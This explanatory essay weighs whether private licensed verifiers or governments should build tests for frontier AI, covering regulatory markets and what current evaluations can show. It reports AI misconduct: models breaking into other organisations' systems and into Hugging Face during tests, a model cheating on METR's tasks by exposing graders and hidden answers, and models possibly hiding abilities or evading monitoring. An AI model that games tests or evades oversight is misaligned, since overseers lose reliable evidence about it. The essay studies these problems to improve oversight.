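# Who should build the tests for advanced AI: private verification firms or governments

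## What an AI test consists of, and who could build it

Third-party testing of artificial intelligence means someone other than a system's developer checks what the system can do and whether the developer's claims about its safety are true. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that company accounts, consumer products and food supply chains all face stricter outside scrutiny than the most capable AI systems, called frontier models. Most testing of these models still happens inside the companies that make them, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

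In 2026 legislators began to work seriously on AI testing. Over the summer it emerged that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each broken into other organisations' computers during tests, as Taylor (2026) recounts in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) surveys plans ranging from audits of particular uses to government approval before release. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, would embed outside evaluators in AI companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). California's SB 813 sets standards for independent verification organisations (IVOs), non-governmental bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems or their developers. All of these plans need tests that work,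 but for many serious risks such tests are immature or missing, and there is disagreement about whether private firms or public bodies should build them.

### Evaluation, audit, standard and certificate

Suppose a developer wants to release a new model, and a government wants to know whether the model could carry out a serious cyberattack.

An evaluation is a procedure that measures what an AI system can do or tends to do. For example, an evaluator might place the model in a simulated company network, give it control of one machine, instruct it to take over the rest and record how far it gets. The result is a measurement, such as 12 takeovers in 50 attempts, and does not determine whether 12 is too many.

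An audit examines a system, or the company that builds it, against stated criteria. An auditor may rerun the simulated attack, but will also check whether the developer tested the version it plans to release, who inside the company can use the model without its safety filters, and whether anyone had the authority to delay the launch. Much of the evidence comes from documents and interviews. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, for any measurement of a model or the organisation behind it. Outsiders who run tests are not always auditors. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, notes that developers sometimes bring in outside assessors just to design a test in a specialised field or to add staff in a busy period.

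A standard is an agreed written specification. For the cyberattack check, it might set the size of the simulated network and the number of attempts the evaluator must report. Certification is a formal statement by a recognised body that a product or company meets a standard.

Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes several of these services, all sold by the British Standards Institution (BSI). One scheme tests finished chatbots and similar applications for things like correct answers and toxicity, and gives the customer the results. Another examines how a firm manages the risks of a particular product and ends in a certificate. BSI also certifies whole organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A company could in principle hold that certificate even if nobody had ever measured whether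 its model can break into a network. A certificate also has no legal force by itself. BSI's scheme for biometric systems follows a procedure in the EU's AI Act, but until BSI is officially designated under the Act, a pass only helps a company prepare for the real assessment.

### Five decisions inside one test

Before a government can act on the cyberattack check, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. A model that finds security flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them, and no measurement can settle how much help to criminals a society should tolerate in exchange for the repairs. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, call such choices value-laden and want democratically accountable bodies to make them. Such a body might decide, for example, that nobody may release a model that would let an untrained person shut down a hospital's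 computers.

Nobody can measure that directly, so a test has to measure a property that stands in for it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, describes the work as building a risk model, an account of how the harm would come about, and turning it into specific questions that a test can plausibly answer. For the hospital, the property could be the share of attempts in which the model takes over a simulated hospital network without human help, or the number of unknown flaws it finds in widely used software. A model may do well on one and badly on the other. The chosen property can also be the wrong one to measure. Anthropic argued in November 2026, as Business Standard reports, that the rate at which a model refuses harmful requests may reveal little about its behaviour in real situations, where a conversation develops over many turns.

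Next, engineers build the simulated network, choose which version of the model to test, and set the tools, computing time and number of attempts it gets. Much of the work is elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators stresses that performance depends on the tools, memory and budget around the model. Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for licensed verifiers, compares testing the bare model to crash-testing an engine without the car in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. The engineers must also keep the test contained. In the summer of 2026 a system running on OpenAI's models found a security loophole during a cyber evaluation and used it to enter the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

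A procedure also needs a pass mark, which expresses the acceptable risk as a number. Suppose a model captures the simulated network in 2 per cent of attempts. An attacker can keep trying, and if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87 per cent. Small tests can also miss this kind of risk, because a model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. An engineer who chooses ten attempts and a pass mark of zero successes is therefore deciding how much risk to accept, even if nobody asked them to. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, says that many evaluations fail to measure how much a model's responses vary.

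Running a test is in principle a separate job from building it, but Thurnherr and colleagues find the boundary blurry. Eliciting a particular model's abilities can take repeated trials on that model, so the builder may need as much access as the tester, and whoever interprets the result may need to know in detail how the builder made the test. Access also limits what a tester can learn. New York State launched its own testing programme in November 2026, with more than 80 scientists, but they can study only what AI companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*.

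The remaining decision is what happens after the result. A bad score may lead to a line in a published report, a repair, a delay or a ban. Legislators also have to choose between requiring developers to take a test and the stronger requirement that they pass it. A federal bill that Biometric Update describes would forbid developers to deploy a covered model unless they comply with an Energy Department testing programme, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day for violations. Connecticut's legislature instead offered a reward in May 2026. Under its voluntary pilot, a company whose product passes gets a seal of approval and evidence it can use if someone sues (Fathom, 2026).

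### Who could make each decision

Different bodies can make these decisions, as they do in other industries. An article in Tech Policy Press notes that the US Food and Drug Administration sets the framework for clinical trials, while drug companies conduct them. When people ask who should "build the tools" for overseeing AI, they are mainly asking who should define the measurable property and design the test procedure. That work produces verification technology, which is the software, test environments and methods that let an outsider check a claim about safety. A government can delegate the work and still decide how much risk is acceptable and what follows from the result. It can also build an excellent test without requiring developers to act on the result.

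Four arrangements recur in the debate. In their pure form they divide the decisions as follows.

| Arrangement | Acceptable risk | Measurable property | Test procedure | Who runs the test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature fixes the test in statute | Legislature | Legislature | Legislature | Legislature names the tester: an agency, an approved laboratory or the developer | Legislature |
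| Government laboratory builds the test | Legislature or executive | Laboratory | Laboratory | Laboratory runs it, under a law or by agreement with the developer | Legislature if testing is compulsory; developer if it is voluntary |
| Licensed private verifier builds the test | Government, as a required outcome | Verifier, unless the outcome is already a number | Verifier | Developer picks a verifier from the licensed ones | Government, through licences and legal benefits or penalties |
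| Developer builds the test | Developer, in its safety framework | Developer | Developer | Developer, which may hire outsiders | Developer |

A safety framework is a developer's published plan for identifying and limiting severe risks from its models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, combines automated tests with expert reviews.

How much a licensed verifier decides depends on how the government words the required outcome. If the outcome is "no more than one takeover in a thousand attempts on a simulated hospital network", the verifier chooses only the test procedure. If it is "no material help to attackers", the verifier also chooses which property to test, and so makes much of the judgement about risk. Under the voluntary schemes, the developer can also decline to be tested, an option the table does not show. Scholl adds in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense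 of safety* that the only meaningful penalty a verifier could impose under Fathom's proposal would cut off its own income from the developer.

Actual schemes combine rows of the table. US executive order 14409, of June 2026, uses a classified benchmark of cyber capability to define which models count as "covered frontier models". The government has therefore chosen both the property to test and the procedure, which most outsiders cannot inspect. Thurnherr and colleagues describe two other combinations. A government laboratory can build tests jointly with contracted experts, which adds specialist skill but requires more coordination. Public bodies or AI companies can also give grants to outsiders who build tests independently, with more freedom to experiment but less quality control. Thurnherr and colleagues would choose case by case. A government laboratory is better suited to a test that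 draws on classified weapons data, while rare technical skill and deep access to a model are easier to find in the private sector, often at the model's developer.

### The bodies that test now

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the federal body that evaluates AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) builds and runs evaluations of advanced models for the British government. Both have tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers fixed safety problems these tests found.

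Outside government, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) assesses how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Curi reports that METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers. Apollo Research is best known for testing whether models deceive the people who oversee them. Transluce develops software for examining how models behave. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* credits these three with some of the strongest independent work and describes them as small outfits that depend on whatever access they can negotiate. Larger commercial firms, including Booz Allen, evaluate AI systems for clients.

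### The two positions

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of the AI developer Anthropic have argued since 2019 that private firms should build the tests. They propose a regulatory market, in which developers must buy oversight from competing private regulators licensed by the government. Elected governments would set the required outcomes and check whether the regulators achieve them. The regulators would compete to invent better methods, some of which would use AI. Hadfield and Clark regard such technology as essential and "unlikely to be built in the public sector", though they do not think the model suits every circumstance. The Washington Examiner article argues against simply having the government fund CAISI to run the tests, because "the tests don’t exist yet." Supporters of licensed verifiers do not necessarily trust developers. Freedman, who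 heads Fathom, and Hadfield (2026) write that public safety should not depend on what companies volunteer to disclose.

Jake Taylor, who helped set up the federal AI safety effort at NIST in 2023 and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, wants a public body, CAISI, to take the lead. It would publish a set of frontier evaluations alongside the classified ones, beginning with biodefence, child safety and the provenance of synthetic material. Engineers working inside or alongside the AI companies would build the evaluations. Federal agencies could then require evidence from those tests for every AI system they buy, including the method and the margin of uncertainty. Taylor cites as a precedent NIST's validation programme for cryptographic products, which dates from 1995, and argues that published methods keep measurement independent of the institutions that produce it. He rejects a plan from Demis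 Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body funded by the frontier developers, because it would place measurement inside the institutions being tested. Taylor also says that the team NIST assembled in 2023 lacked both the money and the access to work this way, and that it still does. He asks Congress to fund the work.

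## The argument that private firms must build the missing technology

Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, made the first version of the case for private regulators, which they had released as a preprint in December 2019, when Clark worked at OpenAI. Their 2026 article in the law journal *Jurimetrics* keeps the model and adds a long critique of existing AI laws and standards. Across the two papers, the argument has five premises:

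1. Legislatures and government agencies can say what they want from AI systems, but cannot turn those aims into technical requirements as fast as AI changes.
2. Industry standards bodies will not close this gap, because they write procedures instead of measurements and do not answer to voters.
3. Better tools for overseeing AI need heavy investment in research, and the public sector is unlikely to build them.
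4. If the law makes developers buy oversight from licensed private regulators, investors will pay for that research.
5. Governments can tell whether the private regulators achieve the outcomes that the public has chosen.

If all five premises are true, governments should choose the outcomes, license the regulators and let them choose the methods. Hadfield and Clark treat the last premise as a condition that governments must work to meet, and warn that the model fails without it.

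### The technical deficit

Hadfield and Clark say that a law has a "technical deficit" when it does not specify in enough detail how developers' systems must perform. They compare AI laws with Canada's safety rules for toys. A soft toy fails if its fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within one second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. Any competent laboratory can run that test and get a clear result. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to assess and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but it does not specify how much risk is acceptable or how to measure it. Requiring a system to be "fair" would not help much either, since statisticians measure fairness in several ways and no system can satisfy all of them.

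Hadfield attributes the deficit mainly to information and speed. In *Private Governance*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, she argues that markets are good at gathering what people on the ground know, while legislatures, courts and agencies struggle to get that knowledge and work too slowly to use it. In the same interview, Freedman, who oversaw the introduction of Colorado's rules for legal cannabis, says that officials there had not foreseen the problems with edible products and coped because they could keep changing the rules. This is a good argument for flexible rules, but the body that changed them was a state government, not a private firm.

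Hadfield and Clark describe Western AI laws accurately, but their article gives reasons to doubt that the deficit is limited to governments. They report that China's standards authority turned a 2023 regulation on generative AI into tests with numerical pass marks, although the effect on the quality and cost of the systems remains unknown. They also write that the methods for predicting and constraining AI behaviour largely do not exist yet. Canada could write a flame test because people already understood how fabric burns. Where nobody knows how to measure a danger from AI, a private firm starts with no more knowledge than a ministry, so the case for private firms depends on their finding out faster.

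### Standards bodies and the democratic deficit

Western governments hope to get the missing detail from private standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Hadfield and Clark call this a false hope. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard that BSI uses to certify companies, requires a business to adopt an AI policy, choose objectives such as fairness, assess its impact on people and keep records. But the business decides what fairness means and how to measure it.

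Hadfield and Clark's deeper complaint is that standards bodies make political choices without political accountability, which they call a "democratic deficit". Engineers from the companies that will use an ISO standard do most of the writing, and the public must pay to read it. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the 14 AI standards that ISO had published by the summer of 2022, under a licence that forbade them to share the texts. In March 2024, the European Court of Justice ruled that European standards must be free to read if EU law refers to them as a way to comply.

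Hadfield and Clark do not think more open committees would solve the problem. Early standards bodies dealt with things like screw threads, where the public had little at stake. When the Franklin Institute in the United States wrote safety standards for steam boilers in 1836, everyone agreed on the goal of preventing explosions on riverboats. AI standards cover matters people disagree about. For example, a 2021 ISO report on bias offers statistical measures for a harm that courts usually judge by examining intentions, effects and earlier cases.

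The boiler comparison works better for some risks than for others. People disagree deeply about what counts as a fair hiring system, but hardly anyone wants an AI model to help terrorists make biological weapons. The comparison is reasonable for biological weapons, although people may still disagree about how much useful biology a model should refuse to discuss for safety. Standards bodies can write detailed tests when engineers know what to test. Hadfield and Clark themselves mention DO-178C, an aviation software standard that a private association wrote and the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts as a way to show compliance. ISO's lack of measurements for AI may therefore reflect the state of the science as much as the nature of standards bodies.

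### How a regulatory market would work

Hadfield and Clark illustrate their approach with the risk that someone uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon. They have in mind red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce something harmful.

The government first sets the required outcome. For some products this can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. For biological weapons, Hadfield and Clark suggest a general principle that a red-teaming company's work must justify "high confidence" that even the best available attacks cannot make the model help non-state groups produce certain dangerous toxins. The government also announces when it will start issuing licences and when developers must have a contract with a licensed company.

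The government then licenses several private regulators, which may be businesses or non-profits. In the biological weapons example, a government licensing agency of experts examines each applicant's methods and decides what counts as "high confidence". The experts reassess the companies often at first and add more specific requirements or numerical measures over time.

Each developer must choose a licensed regulator and pay for its services. Their contract, together with authority from the government, lets the regulator impose requirements on the developer and collect fines. A developer unhappy with the price or service can switch to another licensed regulator.

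The government keeps checking the regulators after it licenses them. For self-driving cars, it could record accidents and work out whether one regulator's clients have too many. For banks, it could check random samples of transactions for money laundering. A regulator that falls short can lose its licence, or keep it only under new conditions.

Hadfield and Clark want the regulators to compete on cost and efficiency, not quality. Developers are the customers, and they may well prefer a lenient regulator to a good one. The licence is meant to remove that option by holding every regulator to the same outcome, so that a regulator can win customers only by reaching it more cheaply or with less trouble for the developer. In the preprint, Clark and Hadfield imagine a market for protecting the image-recognition software in commercial drones against pictures altered to fool it. The known defences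 are expensive and can make the drone worse at its job, so a regulator that invented a cheaper or less harmful one would attract clients.

Under this arrangement, a regulator has little reason to do better than its licence requires. Clark and Hadfield suggest that the government could publish its findings about each regulator, or reward an improvement with temporary exclusive access to part of the market. The government must also be able to measure the outcome, because otherwise the cheapest way for regulators to compete is to test less.

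Hadfield and Clark draw their main precedent from finance. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments required banks to do far more stress testing, risk assessment and reporting. Banks needed software to keep up, and private companies built most of it. This suggests that new legal duties can create a market for compliance technology. But the software companies had the fairly well-defined job of automating rules that governments had already written. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that AI regulators would have the harder job of turning a broad outcome into technical requirements.

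### How Fathom and its allies restate the case

Fathom and its allies have turned the model into a proposal for independent verification organisations (IVOs). Hadfield and Freedman's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* relies more on history than the earlier papers do. They note that American railway companies agreed on time zones and track gauges among themselves, and that FINRA, a private body, regulates thousands of brokerage firms under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Hadfield and Freedman conclude that private organisations handle technical coordination well, but that only governments can make choices about values, set minimum rules for everyone, decide who is liable for harm, and grant or withdraw licences. To get a licence, an IVO would submit a plan for verifying a particular outcome. The government could revoke the licence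 if the plan proved misleading, if the IVO lost its independence or if new technology made its methods obsolete.

Hadfield made a simpler version of this argument in testimony to Canadian members of parliament, published by openparliament.ca. She said that companies such as OpenAI were doing their red-teaming internally, and that a government could certify independent organisations to do it. She thought many talented engineers would like to do this work.

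The original model, from Hadfield and Clark, would oblige developers to buy oversight. In the IVO proposal, Hadfield and Freedman expect much of the demand to come from other incentives, such as a stronger position in court, cheaper insurance and access to customers who insist on verification. Fathom said in June 2026 that verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI, and voluntary for other harm to people and property. It also said that a competitive marketplace fits the voluntary part more naturally than the compulsory part. That is a large concession, because the compulsory part covers the dangers for which tests are most urgently needed. If competition works less well there, it gives less reason to expect private firms to invent those tests.

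### Would investors build the tools?

Hadfield and Clark give several reasons to think that governments will not build the missing technology. Governments struggle to recruit top engineers, and Hadfield and Clark think higher pay would not be enough, because public employees lack the incentives and support to develop new products. Governments also avoid the financial risks of invention, while venture capitalists can back several competing methods and expect some to fail. They add that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the entire US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion. They also point to carmakers that developed systems to recognise an emissions test and change the car's performance to pass it.

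Clark and Hadfield expect some of the necessary skill to come from the AI companies. A safety team at OpenAI, for instance, could leave to form a company that sells its methods to the whole industry. They also think developers would share sensitive data more readily with a private firm under a contract than with a government that might misuse it.

These arguments are reasonable, but they are mostly about governments in general. Neither paper compares a test built by a public laboratory with one built by a private firm. Alphabet's budget shows that companies can raise more money than public research agencies, but Alphabet spends that money on products it expects to sell. Its budget doesn't show that anyone would invest a similar amount in checking those products. UK AISI and CAISI already build some testing tools, which counts against the claim that public bodies are unlikely to do so.

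So far there has been no general legal duty to buy oversight, and the results fit the claim about demand. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), most independent evaluators are still small non-profits. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that they need "a viable business model". The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which campaigns for outside audits of frontier models, relies on donations. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that it had raised $7.5 million at its launch and wanted $13 million to pay for 14 staff. Its founder, Miles Brundage, thinks that insurers and large business customers could create demand for audits even if governments do not. So investors may be waiting for a law, as Hadfield and Clark believe,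 or for commercial customers. Either way, we do not know how much they would then invest in better tests.

The small number of frontier developers is another difficulty. Hadfield and Clark admit that competition is hard to sustain if only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI, because each regulator needs several clients and must also be at risk of losing them. With five frontier developers and three regulators, at least one regulator would have no more than one client and would go out of business if that client left. Investors might not want to take that risk, and the client would be in a strong position to ask for an easier test.

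A global market would help, because a private regulator could apply for licences in many countries, and a developer that hired it could then sell in all of them. Clark and Hadfield point to a scheme for medical devices in which one private audit of a manufacturer counts in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. The number of manufacturers taking part rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, and by then 14 auditing organisations had full or probationary recognition. Private auditors evidently appear when the market is large enough. But these auditors check quality management against standards the governments chose, and the scheme does not depend on them to invent new ways of measuring danger.

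The closest existing example of the full model is the regulation of lawyers in England and Wales. Under a 2007 law, a public board approves and supervises the bodies that regulate lawyers, of which there were nine when the preprint appeared. Clark and Hadfield report that new kinds of legal businesses did well, but that the regulators changed little and mostly kept their old methods. They blame the design, because the regulators grew out of existing professional bodies and a lawyer who wanted to switch regulators would have had to requalify for a different branch of the profession. This explanation is plausible, and AI developers might find switching easier. Still, the best real example of a regulatory market did not produce the innovation in regulation that is the main reason for having one.

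Academic work on the model has so far assumed that some of the hardest conditions are already met. *Both eyes open* (2023), a game-theoretic study of regulatory markets, assumes that a single government sets the regulators' incentives and can make every AI company use a regulator. At a workshop in April 2024, 33 experts discussed how to create those conditions. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?*, they found that governments still needed clear goals for safe AI, more technical expertise and faster procedures. They also wanted licensing systems, insurance arrangements and pilot projects.

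### Can a government check the regulators?

The most serious objection to the model is that it is circular. It rests on the claim that governments cannot work out, in technical terms, what a safe AI system is, yet it relies on the same governments to judge whether a private regulator is making AI systems safe. To tell a good regulator from a bad one, governments would have to measure how safe the systems are, and if they could do that, they could apply the same measurement directly to developers and would have less need for private regulators.

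For common kinds of harm, Hadfield and Clark have a good answer. A government can count car crashes without knowing how to design a braking system. Suppose two regulators each oversee 10,000 self-driving cars making similar journeys. If the first regulator's cars each crash once every 20 years on average, they will have about 500 crashes a year. If the second regulator's cars crash 20 per cent more often, they will have about 600, and chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference. The government can warn the second regulator or take away its licence, and leave it to find out what went wrong.

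This does not work for rare disasters. Suppose that every frontier system causes disasters at the same constant yearly rate, r. The chance of seeing no disasters in n system-years (one system running for one year is one system-year) is then e<sup>−rn</sup>. Setting this chance equal to 5 per cent gives the highest rate compatible with a clean record at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, which is r = ln(20)/n, or about 3/n.

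A government that wanted to show that the yearly rate of disasters per system was below 1 in 1,000 would need about 3,000 system-years without a disaster. With five developers running one system each, that would take 600 years. A bad regulator would also be hard to catch. If its clients' systems each had a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster every year, ten times the limit, it could oversee all five developers for a decade and still have about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no disasters.

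The real position is probably worse, because developers replace their models every few months and an old model's record may be weak evidence about a new one. Counting every copy of a model as a separate system would make the numbers look better, but the copies share the same weaknesses, so they are not independent evidence. And if a disaster reveals that a regulator was incompetent, the licence has already failed.

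Hadfield and Clark also argue that oversight becomes easier when a government supervises perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies. That may be true of AI in banking or hiring, but it doesn't help with frontier models, where there may be no more developers than regulators. Even a small number of supervised organisations can escape scrutiny, as Clark and Hadfield show with the FAA, which had handed much of its certification work to manufacturers' own staff before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. A government inquiry found that one FAA inspector responsible for nearly 400 of these staff had reviewed the work of only nine in the 2014 financial year.

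The best reply to the circularity objection is that a government can measure near misses, which can occur many times a year, instead of waiting for disasters. It could record how often expert testers get dangerous instructions out of an approved model, or how often real users get past its safety filters. The government could also test the regulators by giving them models with planted weaknesses. If a regulator finds all of 60 planted weaknesses, the formula above gives an upper limit of 3/60, so the regulator probably misses no more than about 5 per cent of weaknesses of that kind. Hadfield and Clark suggest a similar test for drones, in which officials would attack the software to see whether the regulator's procedures work. They add that regulators would have a reason to expose competitors who cheat.

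This reply does break the circle, since it is often easier to show that a test has failed than to invent a good one. But it still requires technical judgement. A near miss is evidence about disasters only if the two are connected, and somebody has to understand AI well enough to judge whether they are. If the regulator chooses what to count, it sets the standard by which it will be judged, and if the government chooses, it takes on the technical work that it supposedly could not do. Planted weaknesses also have to resemble the ones that matter, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. When two regulators disagree about whether a model is dangerous, officials must be able to work out which is right.

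Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would need more technical experts of their own, and claim only that their regulatory model might ease the shortage. Private firms could still design most of the tests, run them on every new AI model and bring down their cost. But for catastrophic risks, a government would need its own staff, its own access to the AI models and some of its own tests before it could responsibly license anyone. So for the regulatory model to work, the public sector must control at least some of the technology that Hadfield and Clark think it is unlikely to build.

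## What present tests can and cannot show

Developers, non-profits and government laboratories already run many tests on advanced AI, and some of these have led developers to repair their models. Supporters of licensed private verifiers therefore exaggerate when they say, as they sometimes do, that the tests do not exist yet. But no existing test can show that a highly capable model lacks a dangerous ability, or that it will behave well when it doesn't think anyone is testing it. Many existing tests are also less reliable than their scores suggest. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

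### Five kinds of tool

The simplest test is a set of questions with known answers, scored as a percentage. OpenAI used several such sets to judge whether GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, could help a novice create a biological threat. One set, from the biosecurity group SecureBio, has 322 questions written by virologists. Each question describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), 36 virology experts averaged 22.1 per cent and Astra scored 55.78 per cent.

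This is good evidence that Astra knows more than most virologists about what goes wrong in such experiments, but it doesn't show that a novice with Astra's help could carry one out. On a second set, 108 open questions about mistakes in laboratory procedures, Astra scored 41.36 per cent, below the 54 per cent that marks a strong expert. OpenAI uses both sets to measure the same practical skill, so the result depends on which questions are used. OpenAI also suspects that two of its four tests in this area are saturated, meaning leading models score too high for the tests to tell them apart. It applied its stricter biological safeguards as a precaution, and said that laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

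In an agent task, the tester gives the model a piece of work, some tools and a limit on time or money, and a program usually checks the result. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 programming tasks. In each, the model gets a description of a real software fault and the code from before it was fixed, and must change the code so that hidden checks pass. METR uses agent tasks of different lengths to estimate a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Such results are evidence that a model can do a certain kind of work with certain tools. Agent tasks come closer than question sets to the harm that worries governments, but they are expensive to build and can go wrong in more ways.

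In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, experts or other AI models attack the system and report which attacks worked and how often. Gray Swan, a company that develops such attacks, tested Astra with 1,810 of them, each of which hid a malicious instruction in outside material that the model read during its work. OpenAI reports that the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5 per cent, compared with 27.0 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists and gives the developer something to repair. The percentages allow a fair comparison between two models that faced the same attacks, but they are weak evidence about untried attacks. Comparisons on another, fixed set of attacks can mislead, because OpenAI designed that set to beat its older models, which were therefore bound to do worse on it than Astra.

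A tester can also inspect a model's internals. While a language model runs, it represents information as long lists of numbers called activations. A researcher can train a small statistical tool, called a probe, to recognise a pattern in those numbers, such as one that tends to appear when the model is deceptive. This requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders usually don't have for the leading commercial models. The probe gives each piece of text a score. A high score is a reason to investigate but not proof of deception, because harmless quirks in the model's writing can also set off a probe.

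The process review in an audit uses documents, interviews and records of past incidents to check whether a company does what it claims. METR (2026) did some of this alongside its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI answered a questionnaire, let METR read the model's unedited reasoning and described incidents in which the model had misbehaved inside the company. METR was somewhat reassured, since a company that notices and reports minor misbehaviour would probably notice worse. But it also warned that a future model with a cleaner record could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. METR said that ordinary pre-release testing could not settle the matter, because doing so would take deep access to the company's internal systems. A process review can support claims about how a company behaves, but a company can follow all its procedures and still release a dangerous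 model.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

If a model breaks into a simulated network, the test shows that it can break into that network. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have done a poor job of eliciting it, or the model may have refused to try or hidden what it can do.

A little notation makes this exact. Let s(m) be the model's score when the tester uses method m, where a method includes the instructions, the tools, the computing time and any extra training. The model's real ability, C, is the best score that any possible method would produce:

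C = max s(m), over all possible methods m

A tester tries only a few methods, m<sub>1</sub> to m<sub>k</sub>, and reports the best result, B. If the scoring is accurate, B cannot be higher than the model's ability, C. The test therefore gives a minimum for C, and trying more methods can only raise that minimum. To set a maximum, the tester needs a separate argument that the untried methods would not do much better. OpenAI calls its own tests a "lower bound" on what Astra can do, and says that further training, longer runs or different software might bring out more.

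To enforce a law against releasing models with a dangerous ability, a government needs evidence that a model lacks that ability. Such evidence is hard to get from present tests, whether a ministry or a private firm runs them.

Testers can reduce the problem by assuming that a model could have answered the questions it refused. OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how behind biological weapons, and OpenAI treats the experts' score of 80 per cent as its warning level. Astra scored 63.33 per cent, but it refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal or evasive answer as correct, the score rose to 90 per cent. The lower figure understates what Astra might tell somebody who got past its refusals, and the higher one probably overstates it. An official would reach opposite conclusions from the same answers, depending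 on the scoring rule. Counting refusals as correct is more cautious, but it addresses only one reason a model might fail the test.

Passing results also need careful interpretation, because a model can pass by cheating or by reproducing an answer from its training data, or because the test was too easy.

### How the setup and the scoring change a result

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. It shows how much a result can depend on elicitation, though it does not measure a danger. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent for the same model. The main difference was the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. With ARC Prize's standard harness, which produced the lower score, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other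 harness used features designed by OpenAI that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long histories. With these features, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even at the setting for no reasoning, far above its score at maximum effort with the standard harness. The 99.9 per cent run also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

OpenAI had already described the same kind of gain for GPT-5.6 Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, published in July 2026. Many reports of Astra's launch nevertheless compared its 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made the same comparison. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8 per cent.

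ARC Prize prefers the standard harness for comparing companies because it gives every model the same software. The higher score is more relevant for a safety test, since a criminal would use whatever works best. A tester who had only the standard harness would have underestimated Astra by more than a third. Outside testers, public or private, therefore need the developer's own software and some help using it. OpenAI gave METR a setup guide for its coding software when METR tested Sol.

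METR's test ran into a different problem, because Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. On one task it hid code in its trial answers to reveal the checks that METR would use to mark it. On another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate of Sol's time horizon then depended on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
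|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given; the estimate is beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Its usual rule of counting cheating as failure may underestimate Sol, which might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Counting cheating as success credits Sol with work it didn't do, although a cyberattacker would value the ability to find flaws in a test. METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. METR is independent of OpenAI, Sol's developer, but without a robust measurement of its own, it had to base this conclusion partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, along with the long-term trend in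 AI progress.

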